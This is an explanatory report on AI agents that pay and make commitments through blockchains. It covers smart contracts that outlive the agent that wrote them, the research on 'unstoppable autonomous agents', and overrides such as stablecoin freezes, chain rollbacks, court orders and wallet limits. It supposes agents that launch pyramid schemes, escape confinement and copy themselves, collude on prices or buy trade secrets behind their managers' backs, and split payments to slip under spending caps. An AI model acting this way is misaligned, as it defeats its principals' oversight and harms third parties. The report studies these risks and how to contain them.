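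The newer products also leave people in charge. MetaMask, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, opened early access to an Agent Wallet on June 8, 2026, and crypto.news reports that the wallet trades only under rules the user sets. Robinhood keeps its customers' agents in accounts separate from the customers' main assets. Wu finds that most agents on blockchains have similar limits, such as spending caps.

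Allen and colleagues separate three ideas that advertising for these products tends to treat as one. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning rather than just following fixed rules. It has execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides only automation, meaning the agent can pay without a person approving each payment, and an ordinary bank can offer that too.

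An agent allowed to pay without asking can make expensive mistakes even if its creator still controls it. In February 2026, someone on X asked Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent created by an OpenAI engineer, for 4 SOL (about $310), supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The request was probably a joke. The agent sent 52.4 million of its own LOBSTAR tokens, 5% of the total supply, which BlockEden.xyz values at between $250,000 and $450,000.

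### Why a contract outlives the agent that wrote it

Switching an agent off stops it from acting again, but doesn't undo deals it has already put into a smart contract, because the contract runs on the blockchain's computers and not on the agent's. The agent had to sign to deploy the contract and to pay money into it. After that, anyone who meets the conditions in the code can call a function and collect the money.

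Suppose the first bicycle maker switches off its agent in the second week of the quarter. If a manager then bids $45, the oracle reports the bid and the contract sends the firm's $100,000 to the rival, as it would have before. If neither firm bids too high, the rival's agent can call the closing function after the quarter ends, and both deposits go back to the addresses they came from. But if the only copy of the first agent's key was in a TEE, and the firm has wiped the machine, its $100,000 goes back to an address nobody can spend from.

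Shutting the agent down can also make a deal harder to leave. If the contract had let the two agents cancel by both signing, the firm would have lost the ability to provide one of the two signatures it needed. A principal who wants to get out should therefore check which powers the contract gives the agent's key before shutting down the agent.

How long a contract keeps paying depends on where its money comes from. One that holds $60,000 and pays a supplier $5,000 a month runs out of money after a year. A pyramid scheme, which pays earlier members with later members' money, can continue as long as people join. Marino and Juels warn of a "long tail" of harm from such contracts, which may attract victims long after their author has gone. A contract that relies on an oracle is less durable because it stops paying if the oracle stops reporting.

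### Three sources of harm

Marino and Juels's main example is the pyramid scheme. They imagine someone telling an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launching the scheme as the easiest way to do so. They argue that blockchains add three sources of harm that don't arise when an agent uses ordinary money.

The first, autonomy, means here that nobody may be able to prevent or reverse what the agent does. A bank can halt a suspicious payment or freeze an account, and governments rely on banks to do so. On a blockchain, the main control points are the exchanges and other businesses where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An agent that never used them, or chose lax ones, would avoid most of this control. It might also do nothing suspicious for a long time, for instance by trading lawfully to fund a harmful plan.

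A blockchain address carries no name, so investigators might identify the fraudulent contract but not the agent behind it, and couldn't stop that agent from writing another. They might not even know that an AI system wrote the contract, which would make it hard to measure how much harm agents cause.

Marino and Juels use "automaticity" to mean that smart contracts pay without either side needing to trust the other, which helps an agent find suppliers and collaborators. Schelling observed that a company can borrow because others can sue it. Nobody can usefully sue an AI agent whose owner is unknown, but a supplier has less need to sue if it can see the money locked in a contract. A business that rents out computers might serve such an agent without learning that its customer was a machine.

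Marino and Juels worry most about agents that offer rewards for crimes, but a contract can't detect whether a crime has happened. Allen and colleagues describe a possible solution, using the example of a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. Before the crime, the vandal chooses a distinctive mark to leave, such as a giant red balloon, and secretly records this detail with the contract. Afterwards the vandal reveals it, and a language model serving as the contract's oracle checks whether news reports mention it. If they do, the claim is probably genuine, since only the culprit could have known the detail in advance. The oracle's operator could intervene by having the model refuse requests that look criminal. To recognise them, the model would need to have access to the contract's code, since a question about a balloon seems harmless. Criminals could also set up their own oracle that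 refuses nothing.

Marino and Juels support their argument with scenarios and with crimes that people already commit using cryptocurrency, but they don't measure how often agents do such things. They acknowledge that public records can help investigators identify the owner of an address, that some contracts contain an exit, and that Ethereum's users have reversed its record at least once. The danger may also be smaller than they suggest if developers succeed in making agents safe.

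### Agents that nobody can shut down

An agent with full execution autonomy would go beyond anything described so far. Allen and colleagues call such systems "unstoppable autonomous agents." They say someone might release one on purpose, possibly with malicious aims, or an agent doing ordinary work might escape its confinement and copy itself.

They consider the necessary abilities to be emerging quickly, but the research they cite is mixed. In one study, models made working copies of themselves on the machine where they were already running. In another, models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers but failed to complete the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Newer models may do better. Companies that rent out computers decide whether to check identities, and a host that accepts cryptocurrency without asking who is paying lacks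 that safeguard.

Allen and colleagues don't name any existing agent that meets their definition. TEE_HEE fell well short of it because it depended on one machine and one model service. An agent spread across many independent hosts would be harder to stop because no single company could shut it down. Their survey lists how to detect and shut down such an agent among its open questions. They doubt that a reputation system would be enough, since an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage.

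Regulators and prosecutors may have trouble finding someone to hold responsible. In the United States, financial rules for cryptocurrency apply mainly to businesses that exchange or administer it, and an agent that pays other agents from its own wallet does neither. Prosecutors there have charged a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, on the theory that maintaining such a service amounts to running a regulated business. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator is if an agent funds, deploys and runs a service by itself.

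Wu writes that existing regulation can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, and that the unsettled cases involve anonymous developers and decentralised hosts. A bicycle maker that had locked itself out of its agent would therefore probably remain liable for what the agent did, but it might be unable to obey a court order to stop the agent.

### How independent are today's agents?

Much of the evidence suggests that agents on blockchains are less independent than their promoters claim. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) starts with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that market databases label as AI. It identifies 1,035 that offered trading or investment services and studies ten of these closely.

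Only three of the ten traded with pooled funds. Two used passive strategies, such as moving money wherever it earned the most interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public addresses, but even for those four, Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether a program or a person had started each transaction, because a blockchain records only that the key was used, and either could have used it.

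They also interviewed developers of the two most prominent systems for building such agents. The team behind ElizaOS said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The team at Virtuals Protocol, where people had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, said few of them could do advanced trading.

These findings are narrower than some reports suggest. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* mentions the 1,900 projects alongside its claim that most platforms show no clear sign of autonomous trading. But Yu and colleagues looked for such signs in only ten projects, which they chose for variety and size and say don't represent the whole market. They write in their summary that "many" of the ten lacked clear evidence. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove that people made the trades. The projects date from October 2024 to November 2025,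 before some of the newest wallets and models.

The agents often controlled little money compared with the excitement around them. The token of ai16z, the project that launched ElizaOS, was worth $2.7 billion at its peak in January 2025. At the end of November 2025, its agent managed $138,957 and Truth Terminal managed $17,485. Across eleven projects, token holders had relied on claims of autonomy that they could not check. By February 2026, the agents' funds in these projects were $34.3 million in profit, while the 925,323 people and firms whose wallets had held the tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million.

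*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (October 2026) calls the study by Yu and colleagues the most systematic audit of the field so far, but notes that it measured a token market, not how well agents trade. It adds that a trader has very little evidence for judging whether an agent follows the rules it was given.

Allen and colleagues also conclude that AI and cryptocurrency are still at a very early stage of being useful together. Ari Juels, who edited the survey with Giulia Fanti, said in a University of Bern announcement that "combining the two naively can be like soldering Jell-O". The survey adds that supporters have yet to show with figures why agents should pay through blockchains when centralised services can do the same job.

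The warnings and the doubts come from overlapping groups. Juels also co-wrote the paper on the three sources of harm and is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops oracles. The study of 1,900 projects has an author from the research group behind the survey and others from a cryptocurrency investment firm and a blockchain developer. The finding that the industry's agents are mostly unimpressive is somewhat more believable because people with such ties have little to gain from it.

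Many supposedly autonomous agents may have a person behind them who could stop them. But an agent that really was running unattended, as Marino and Juels fear, would look the same on the blockchain.

Yu and colleagues want developers to prove that a program, not a person, started each trade. TEE_HEE's attestation offered something close to this for its posts, although its developers could still shut it down. Investors who only want to know that an AI system is trading could therefore accept an agent that its owner can stop. A rival firm relying on the agent to keep a promise would also want assurance that the owner can't stop it, because stopping it could break the promise.

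## Which deals on a blockchain can still be undone

Even if a firm can't stop its own agent, someone else may be able to undo the agent's deal. Token issuers have frozen billions of dollars, and in August 2026 the operators of one blockchain erased nearly two hours of its history, although Marino and Juels treat blockchain payments as irreversible. An override is a person's or institution's power to cancel, pause or reverse a deal after the parties have made it. The overrides available for the bicycle makers' $40 pact depend on how the agents built the contract, which token they paid in and which blockchain they used.

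### Administrator keys

A blockchain normally keeps the code at an address fixed. Developers who want to be able to correct mistakes therefore split a contract in two, which makes it upgradeable. One part, called a proxy, holds the money and stores the address of the other part, which contains the rules. When someone calls the proxy, it applies the rules at that address to its own balance. Whoever holds the administrator key can change the stored address, and so change the rules for money already in the contract.

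Replacing a contract's rules is the quickest override, because it takes a single transaction. Suppose the agents copied the $40 contract from a template whose developer kept the key needed to do this. The developer could install a rule that returns both deposits at once, or one that sends all $200,000 to the developer. The rival's agent therefore has to check both the rules and who can replace them. Many projects divide the key among several people so that nobody can act alone.

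In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million of ether, Ethereum's own currency, from Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The thief later put much of it into contracts managed through an application called Oasis. A year after the theft, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to help recover the assets. The holders of Oasis's administrator keys changed the application's upgradeable part and moved about $225 million out of the thief's control.

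An administrator can reach only money that the contract still controls, and an attacker can gain the administrator's power. On Neutron, a small blockchain, token holders could vote to hand over control of applications. Protos reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (2026) that in September 2026 an attacker spent $20,199 on enough tokens to win such a vote, then drained about $9.3 million from two applications.

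### Companies that issue the token

A stablecoin is itself a smart contract, which records how many tokens each address holds. Its issuer can blocklist an address, including another contract's, and every transfer from that address then fails. If the bicycle makers paid their deposits in USDC, its issuer, Circle, could freeze the $40 contract even though the contract has no administrator key. The freeze would block both the forfeit and the refund, so it would stop the deal without giving anyone their money back.

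The largest test of issuers' power to freeze stablecoins came on October 29, 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in around 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Tether says it acted within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, but the timeline in Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* puts the first freezes about an hour after the money began to leave.

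Before the first freezes, the thieves turned about $786 million of stablecoins into tokens that no issuer could freeze, accepting prices 12 to 26% below the market to sell quickly. They also deposited 59.9 million USDT with Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, and borrowed about $44 million of ether against it. The thieves now have the ether, and the USDT, which Tether could freeze, is in a pool that other people use.

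Freezing stolen tokens also doesn't return them to their owners. The first stolen money Binance recovered was $27.8 million in a stablecoin called USD1. Its issuer, BitGo, moved the tokens from the hackers' wallet to Binance without the holder's consent, as Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT over the years and returned about 1.2 billion, roughly a sixth, to owners and law enforcement. However, the frozen total includes tokens it had frozen only days earlier.

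The issuer decides whether to freeze tokens, often at the request of the police, and need not wait for a public order. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two addresses on information from American authorities, who put the addresses on their sanctions list the next day. An issuer would probably respond more slowly to a manager who regrets a $100,000 deal that the firm's own agent signed.

### Exchanges where tokens become money

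Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, so the next chance to do so usually comes when someone tries to exchange them for dollars. In Financial Express' *Binance hack*, Patrick Tan, a lawyer at the analysis firm ChainArgos, explains that the exchange or broker receiving the coins must be willing and able to freeze them. Otherwise, the police need the private keys.

Whoever holds the money decides when this chance comes. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and within days they had converted part of it to bitcoin and other assets and spread them over thousands of addresses, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). An exchange then has to recognise a deposit from one of those addresses as stolen. The bitcoin from the Binance theft, worth about $1.47 billion, was still at 19 addresses when Crypto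 Valley Journal described it, and had not reached any exchange that could refuse it.

### Validators who refuse or halt

On many blockchains, the operators who approve new blocks are called validators. If enough of them ignore transactions from an address, its owner can't spend any token it holds.

On May 22, 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on smart contracts on the blockchain Sui. Sui's validators then blocked the thief's transactions. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, meaning the tokens it and its supporters have locked up. At the time, validators with two-thirds of the stake had to approve a transaction, so validators with a little more than a third of the stake could block one. Digital Money Box's *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* quotes the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, as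 saying that a large number of validators were ignoring the thief's addresses. The validators trapped $162 million, which the thief had been too slow to exchange, as Jakobson notes in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*.

Returning the money was harder, because only the thief had the keys to move it. The validators voted on an upgrade to Sui's software that would move the tokens without those keys. Within a week of the theft, validators with 90.9% of the stake had agreed, according to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). The tokens were to go to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, a security auditor and the foundation. The upgrade left earlier transactions in place, but it showed that validators with a large enough majority of the stake can spend from an address without its key.

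On Ethereum, a majority of operators can only delay a transaction by leaving it out of their own blocks, because any other operator can include it when its turn comes. In late 2022, American sanctions led the operators behind most new blocks to leave out transactions with Tornado Cash. If operators leave a transaction out of three-quarters of blocks, it waits for four blocks on average, or 48 seconds. To keep it out for good, a majority would also have to reject other operators' blocks that contain it.

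Some networks built on top of Ethereum give emergency powers to a small committee. In April 2026 the Security Council of one of them, Arbitrum, froze $71 million of ether stolen from Kelp DAO, a service that runs on smart contracts. The council couldn't move the ether further without a vote of token holders, according to Frances in *Arbitrum Freezes $71M in ETH Linked to Kelp DAO Exploit*. Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* reports that the council froze another 8,426 ether after the Binance theft. In CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, Ari Redbord of the analysis firm TRM Labs says that bitcoin and ether "cannot be frozen", which fairly describes the two main networks but not every network that carries ether.

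Validators can also stop a whole blockchain. When the Neutron attacker moved tokens to Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, the validators there halted it for more than 24 hours and trapped over $2.2 million. The halt also delayed everyone else's payments on Cosmos Hub. Neutron paused too, and the attacker kept only about a fifth of the $9.5 million initially lost.

Halting a blockchain does little to recover money that is on another one. In 2026, hackers took about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from the reserves of Liquid Network, a separate blockchain that exchanges use to settle bitcoin trades quickly. Liquid halted all new transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). But the reserves were on the main Bitcoin network, which Liquid's halt did not affect.

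### Rewriting the record

Cronos, a blockchain associated with the exchange Crypto.com, went further and discarded part of its history. On August 30, 2026, an attacker pushed up the price of a thinly traded token about a hundredfold, used it as collateral and borrowed $120.4 million from a lending service called Tectonic. The Cronos team noticed after about 36 minutes, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), but the validators did not halt the blockchain until nearly two hours after the attack began. They then returned the chain to the last block before the attack and restarted it about nine hours later.

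The Cronos rollback reversed about $111.2 million. Another $9.19 million had already moved to other blockchains, which keep their own records. The rollback also cancelled every unrelated transaction made during the 1 hour and 54 minutes it erased. Coordination was relatively easy because Cronos has only 33 validators, all invited, according to Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind*.

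Ethereum's best-known reversal took longer and left past transactions on the record. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a mistake in its code and took ether then worth about $60 million, as Landis and Schwartzbach recount. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Developers used that time to write a new version of Ethereum's software, which would move the ether into a contract where investors could reclaim it.

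Most of the network adopted the new version on July 20. A minority refused, and their version continues as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen coins. A rule change that can split a network like this is called a hard fork. It can undo a deal only for people who accept the new version, and the coins on both blockchains may keep some value.

In *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, Daodu (2026) argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist a deliberate rewind because thousands of independent operators would have to coordinate, not because of any mathematical guarantee. The history fits this argument. In August 2010, when Bitcoin was small, its users abandoned several hours of blocks after a bug let someone create 184 billion bitcoins. Ethereum was a year old when it undid the theft from The DAO in 2016, and The DAO held about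 a seventh of all ether. Ethereum has not rewound its record for the Bybit or Binance thefts, which were many times larger in dollars, and it would certainly not do so for a sum as small as a bicycle maker's deposit.

### What courts can do

A court has to give orders to people who can sign transactions, as it did with Oasis. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial centre where Binance's main regulator is based. In the United States, Redbord explains, the police can follow a stablecoin freeze with a seizure warrant that requires the issuer to transfer the tokens to a government account. The government must show in a civil forfeiture case that the money was connected to the crime before it can keep the tokens or give them to the victims. Financial Express reports that legal experts are unsure who can claim frozen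 funds when a case crosses borders.

A court could help the first bicycle maker without changing the $40 contract. If the maker's deposit had already gone to the rival, the court could order the rival to repay $100,000 from its bank account. If the deposits were still in the contract, the court could order the company that runs the oracle to report no bids, and the contract would then return both deposits after the closing date. But a court might refuse to help a firm recover money it had staked on an illegal cartel, and an order is of little use against an agent whose owner nobody can identify.

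Prosecutors can still pursue the people behind a contract when nobody can switch it off. US authorities accused the leaders of Forsage, an alleged investment scam, of stealing hundreds of millions of dollars over two and a half years. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes the scheme's smart contracts as extremely difficult to shut off.

The main American ruling on contracts that nobody can alter concerns Tornado Cash, a service that pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to whom. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its central contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use, and six users sued.

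On November 26, 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone from using these contracts, so the court held that they were not property and that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by listing them.

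The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, and the following month a district court in Texas barred the department from enforcing the original designation. Tornado Cash's contracts still work. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the Binance attackers funded the wallet they used for the theft with three small withdrawals from Tornado Cash.

The ruling interprets one sanctions law, which Congress could change, and covers only contracts that nobody can alter. It also doesn't protect the people involved. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Two bicycle makers that used an unalterable contract to fix prices would still be liable for price-fixing.

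### Reversing a payment and reversing its effects

All these overrides change who holds a token, but they can't undo what people did in response to a payment. Suppose a shop shipped a bicycle after receiving payment on Cronos during the discarded two hours. The rollback would return the buyer's money, but the buyer would still have the bicycle. The shop would have to ask for payment again or for the bicycle back.

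Where the loss is only money, compensation can work as well as a reversal. Binance set aside about $6.34 billion of its own funds so that its customers would lose nothing, even though much of the stolen cryptocurrency could not be recovered. Compensation can also cover things that cannot be returned but have a market price, such as an hour of computing time already used or battery cells already built into bicycles.

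Deals that disclose information are the hardest to undo. A firm that gets its money back after buying a trade secret still knows the secret. A judge can forbid the firm to use what it learned, but nobody can tell from a bid of $39 what information led to it. An AI agent could commit to deleting the information if the sale falls through, as Schlegel and Sun propose, but someone would have to build in that commitment before the agent reads the information.

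### A deal that is over in six minutes

Suppose the first bicycle maker's agent wants to know how many cells each competitor has reserved for the next quarter. The battery supplier's agent offers to sell the order list for $100,000. Neither firm's managers know about the deal. The buyer already has an encrypted copy, and code in a TEE has confirmed that the copy contains the real list.

1. At 14:00, the buyer's agent puts $100,000 of USDC into a contract. The contract will pay the supplier's agent when it submits the key that decrypts the file, which the contract can check against a hash.
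2. At 14:01, the supplier's agent submits the key. The hash matches, and the contract pays. The key is now on a public blockchain.
3. At 14:02, the buyer's agent decrypts and reads the list.
4. At 14:03, the supplier's agent exchanges the USDC for ether.
5. At 14:04, it sends the ether to a company that rents out computers, and its job starts running.
6. At 14:06, the buyer's agent sees that a competitor has reserved too few cells. It orders 20,000 from another supplier before the competitor can.

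The table shows how quickly people responded in four of the cases above.

| Case | Time from the attack to the response | Frozen or reversed | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, 2026 | 30 minutes to an hour for the first stablecoin freezes | About $2.4 billion by Tether and Circle | About $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether |
| Cronos, 2026 | Nearly two hours to halt | $111.2 million | $9.19 million |
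| Sui, 2025 | Within a day to freeze, a week to approve the return | $162 million | About $61 million |
| The DAO, 2016 | About five weeks | About $60 million | The attacker's coins on Ethereum Classic |

Even the fastest response would have come at 14:30. By then the USDC would belong to whoever sold the ether, so Circle would be freezing a stranger's money. A rollback like the one on Cronos would return the $100,000 to the bicycle maker, which would then have the list for free. The company that rented out the computers would lose its payment after doing the work. Nothing on the blockchain could remove the list from the memory of the buyer's agent or cancel the agent's order for 20,000 cells.

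These response times are also shorter than those to expect for a deal between agents, because a theft of millions is conspicuous. A deal in which both agents use their own keys and spend within their limits looks like ordinary business, so the delay would depend mostly on when a manager noticed. OpenAI's security monitoring took eight days to raise the alarm about the break-in at Hugging Face.

The $40 pact leaves more time, because its deposits stay in the contract for a quarter. A manager who discovers it in the second week could ask a court to order Circle to freeze the deposits or the oracle's operator to withhold its reports. But the agents would already have bought two weeks' worth of cells at prices they had agreed to hold down, and the supplier would have to sue both firms for the difference.

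## Cancellation rights and what they do to a deal's credibility

Courts and token issuers usually step in late, so the first bicycle maker would do better to set up a way out before its agent signs anything. It can build one into the wallet its agent pays from or into the contract that holds the deal. The firm controls the wallet, but the agents write the contract, and the two agents behind the $40 pact left out a cancel function.

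### Limits on the wallet

A wallet can itself be a smart contract that releases money only under its owner's rules. Suppose the firm's wallet has three keys, one each for the agent, the purchasing manager and the finance director. The agent wants to pay its $100,000 deposit into the pact.

1. The wallet has a spending cap, which the finance director sets. The agent's key alone can move up to $20,000 a day. The cap gives the firm no say over payments below it, but this one is too large.
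2. Larger payments need a joint signature from any two of the three keys. The agent signs and asks the managers. Either can sign, and their power to refuse ends when one of them does.
3. The signed payment then waits 48 hours, during which either manager can cancel it alone. Once the delay ends and the transfer runs, the wallet has no further control over the money.
4. The agent's key expires at the end of each month unless the finance director renews it. Expiry stops new payments but does not affect money already in the pact.

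If a manager does nothing, a payment that still needs a signature stays in the wallet, but a payment in its waiting period goes through when the period ends. A delay therefore helps only if someone reads the notices. Joint signatures are safer, although a manager who gets 200 requests a day will probably sign without reading them.

An agent can get around a daily cap by paying the deposit in five instalments of $20,000. A cap on the total paid to any one address would stop that, unless the agent splits the deal between several contracts. Wallet limits do not affect deals that move no money, such as cooperation between two copies of DupocBot.

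These limits barely reduce the pact's credibility, because the managers' power over the deposit ends before the money reaches the contract, and the deal takes effect only after that. The rival waits two days longer and can then rely on the deposit as before. The same delay would have given managers two days to notice the secret purchase of the order list, which took six minutes without it.

### Exits inside the contract

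Once the deposit is in the pact, the firm needs a way out written into the pact's code. The simplest is an expiry date, which takes effect automatically and can't be brought forward. A one-month pact that both finance directors must sign to renew will end within a month if either of them objects or does nothing.

A pause function stops the contract from moving money while people investigate. Suppose each finance director can use it once, for up to 14 days, at any time before the contract returns the deposits. The pause must also stop the contract's clock. Under the original terms, either agent can close the pact a week after the quarter ends. If the clock kept running, a firm could bid $45 on the last day and have its director pause the contract for 14 days, blocking the oracle's report. The closing date would pass during the pause, and once it ended, the firm's agent could try to collect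 its deposit before the report arrived.

An escape clause ends the deal. *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2016) works out what such a clause needs. Ending an ordinary contract is passive, because courts stop hearing claims that someone broke it. A smart contract would keep making payments, so its code must include a way to stop them. The paper adapts three kinds of cancellation from contract law.

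| Kind | Who can use it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Termination by right | Only the party to whom the contract gives the right | Any agreed conditions come first, such as a termination fee |
| Rescission by agreement | All parties together | One party offers to cancel and all the others accept |
| Rescission by court | Only the appropriate court | A legal ground exists, such as fraud, duress or certain mistakes |

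All three must stop every automatic payment and compensate anyone who has already done part of the work. Otherwise, the parties would end up in court over the unpaid work, and avoiding court is one of the main reasons to use a smart contract.

Marino and Juels expected mistakes to be common, since few people are confident reading code. In the earlier example of a pact, the code compared prices in cents with a limit in dollars. If one firm noticed the mistake before signing and kept quiet, a court might cancel the deal. If both missed it, the court might order them to correct that one term, a remedy called reformation. Correcting the limit is easy if the contract stores it as a value that a function can change. Changing the logic is harder, because drafters would have to make the contract upgradeable from the start.

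The paper's sample code shows how easily cancellation can go wrong. The hirer pays the full price of a job into the contract in advance, and neither the hirer nor the court can cancel until the worker has proposed a sum for the work done so far and the hirer has approved it. A worker who proposes nothing can block everyone, including the court, which breaks the paper's rule that neither party may obstruct the court. When cancellation does go through, the code pays the worker the agreed sum and then sends the worker the rest of the money too, so a hirer who cancelled a $12,000 job halfway through would still pay the full $12,000. The paper presents the code as a simplified prototype, but the agents in the bicycle case might copy a template like it.

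The sample also uses a command that, in 2016, would delete a contract from Ethereum. Since an upgrade in March 2024, the command usually just sends out the contract's ether and leaves the code in place. Marino and Juels preferred to give the contract a one-way switch, a method that still works. Once someone with the right to cancel flips the switch, no other function can run.

### What a right to cancel costs

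Let q now be the probability that someone cancels the forfeit after a firm breaks the deal, so that the firm gets its deposit back. To a firm tempted to defect, a cancelled forfeit is the same as a breach that the oracle missed. The earlier condition for an unreliable oracle therefore applies, with 1 − q as the chance that the firm really loses its deposit d:

d > 2/(1 − q).

The last column of the table applies the same formula to a breach worth $60,000, the figure used earlier for an ordinary quarter.

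| Chance of cancellation after a breach (q) | The deposit must exceed | For a breach worth $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $60,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | $66,667 |
| 0.5 | 4 | $120,000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | $600,000 |
| 1 | No deposit is enough | No deposit is enough |

The firms' $100,000 deposits are large enough as long as q stays below 0.4. At q = 0.9, each firm would have to lock up more than $600,000, which costs about $7,500 in interest per quarter at 5% a year. The larger deposits would also expose six times as much money to a corrupt oracle. If the oracle also misses half of all breaches, the required deposit doubles.

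A rival can easily underestimate q by looking at how often a firm has cancelled deals, because a manager who cancels one honest deal in a hundred may cancel every forfeit of the firm's own money. If the firm that broke the deal can cancel its own forfeit, q is close to 1 and the deposit is worthless as a commitment. If only the other firm can cancel it, q is close to 0, because that firm would be giving up $100,000. The contract can therefore safely let each firm waive a forfeit that it is due to receive.

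A right to cancel also weakens threats, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose one agent in a game of Chicken has committed to going straight, and its manager will make it swerve with probability q if a crash is coming. The other agent gets −1 if it swerves. If it goes straight, it expects

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10.

Going straight is better only when q is above 9/11, or about 0.82. The threat therefore still works when there is an 80% chance that a human will cancel it, while a deposit of 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails once that chance exceeds 50%. A human veto can thus ruin a useful deal but leave a dangerous threat in force, because it is too risky for the other side to test whether the human will use it.

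### Exits that cost less

The formula assumes that cancelling removes the penalty for a past breach. A contract can instead require notice, so that cancellation applies only to later auctions and the deposit still covers earlier bids. The rival then knows the pact is ending and can bid freely from the same day. A firm that leaves gets 1 in the next auction instead of 5, so it has no reason to leave just to outbid a rival that is still bound. A deposit just above 2 is still enough.

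A notice period doesn't suit the $40 pact, though. If a manager finds out that the firm has joined a cartel, every further week under the pact adds to the offence, so the manager needs to be able to cancel at once. This makes the pact less credible, which is good for everyone except the colluders.

The firms could also agree on a list of permitted reasons for cancelling. Suppose either may cancel if the supplier's published stock falls below one week's supply, which happens in one quarter out of twenty. If the firms can't foresee this when they bid, q is 0.05 and the deposit has to be just over 2.1. If they can see the stock before bidding, the pact fails in a shortage and holds the rest of the time. But the contract now needs an oracle to report the stock, and the list covers only the emergencies that someone anticipated.

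A neutral person could decide case by case whether to cancel. The required deposit then depends on how often that person excuses a real breach, not on how many false reports they throw out. If they excuse one real breach in ten, the deposit must exceed 2.2. Honest firms may even find the pact easier to join, because someone can correct a false report from the oracle.

The neutral party can become a target for bribes, as Schelling's third party was. Forkast, a news site that covers blockchains, describes a proposal for Ethereum tokens whose transfers a panel could reverse. Supporters of the proposal point out that creators could choose whether to use such tokens and that anyone could see in the code that transfers were reversible. Critics object that the panel's members might collude. With $100,000 at stake and a panel of five that decides by majority, a firm could offer three members up to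 about $33,000 each.

Compensation, by contrast, lets a firm leave for any reason at a price. Suppose a firm can leave in the middle of an auction if it pays its rival 3. If it leaves and outbids the rival, it gains 5 and keeps 5 − 3 = 2, while the rival gets 0 + 3 = 3. The rival is no worse off than under the pact, but the firm would have done better to stay. If a shortage raises the value of outbidding from 5 to 9, the firm leaves and keeps 9 − 3 = 6, and the rival still gets 3.

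An exit fee of 3 is equivalent to a deposit of 3, so it doesn't make the deal less credible. For the same reason, a firm whose agent signed without permission would have to pay for its agent's mistake. The fee goes to the rival, so it doesn't help the battery supplier, whose prices the pact held down.

Agents that want to collude have no reason to include any of these exits. Limits on an agent's wallet are more dependable because the firm sets them itself, before its agent has any contact with the other side.

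### Shared infrastructure and payment mandates

A firm would not have to build all this alone if agents used common systems. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "agent infrastructure", shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, as opposed to driver training. Their list of nine kinds includes commitment devices, which enforce commitments between agents, and rollbacks, which help void or undo an agent's actions.

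Commitment devices and rollbacks have different purposes. Chan and colleagues consider commitment devices most important for avoiding cooperation problems between agents, and most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Rollbacks mainly help when someone misuses an agent or the agent pursues the wrong goals, and they are useful immediately, even if few others adopt them.

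That last point is convincing for decisions inside one company. Chan and colleagues' examples are pay changes and the management of internal data, where a firm can restore the old records without asking anyone. In a deal between two firms, one firm's rollback takes away what the other was promised. If the bicycle makers' agents used both tools, the q in the formula above would come from the rollback. Chan and colleagues treat the conditions for undoing a decision as a separate question, but a rival would need to know those conditions before relying on the commitment.

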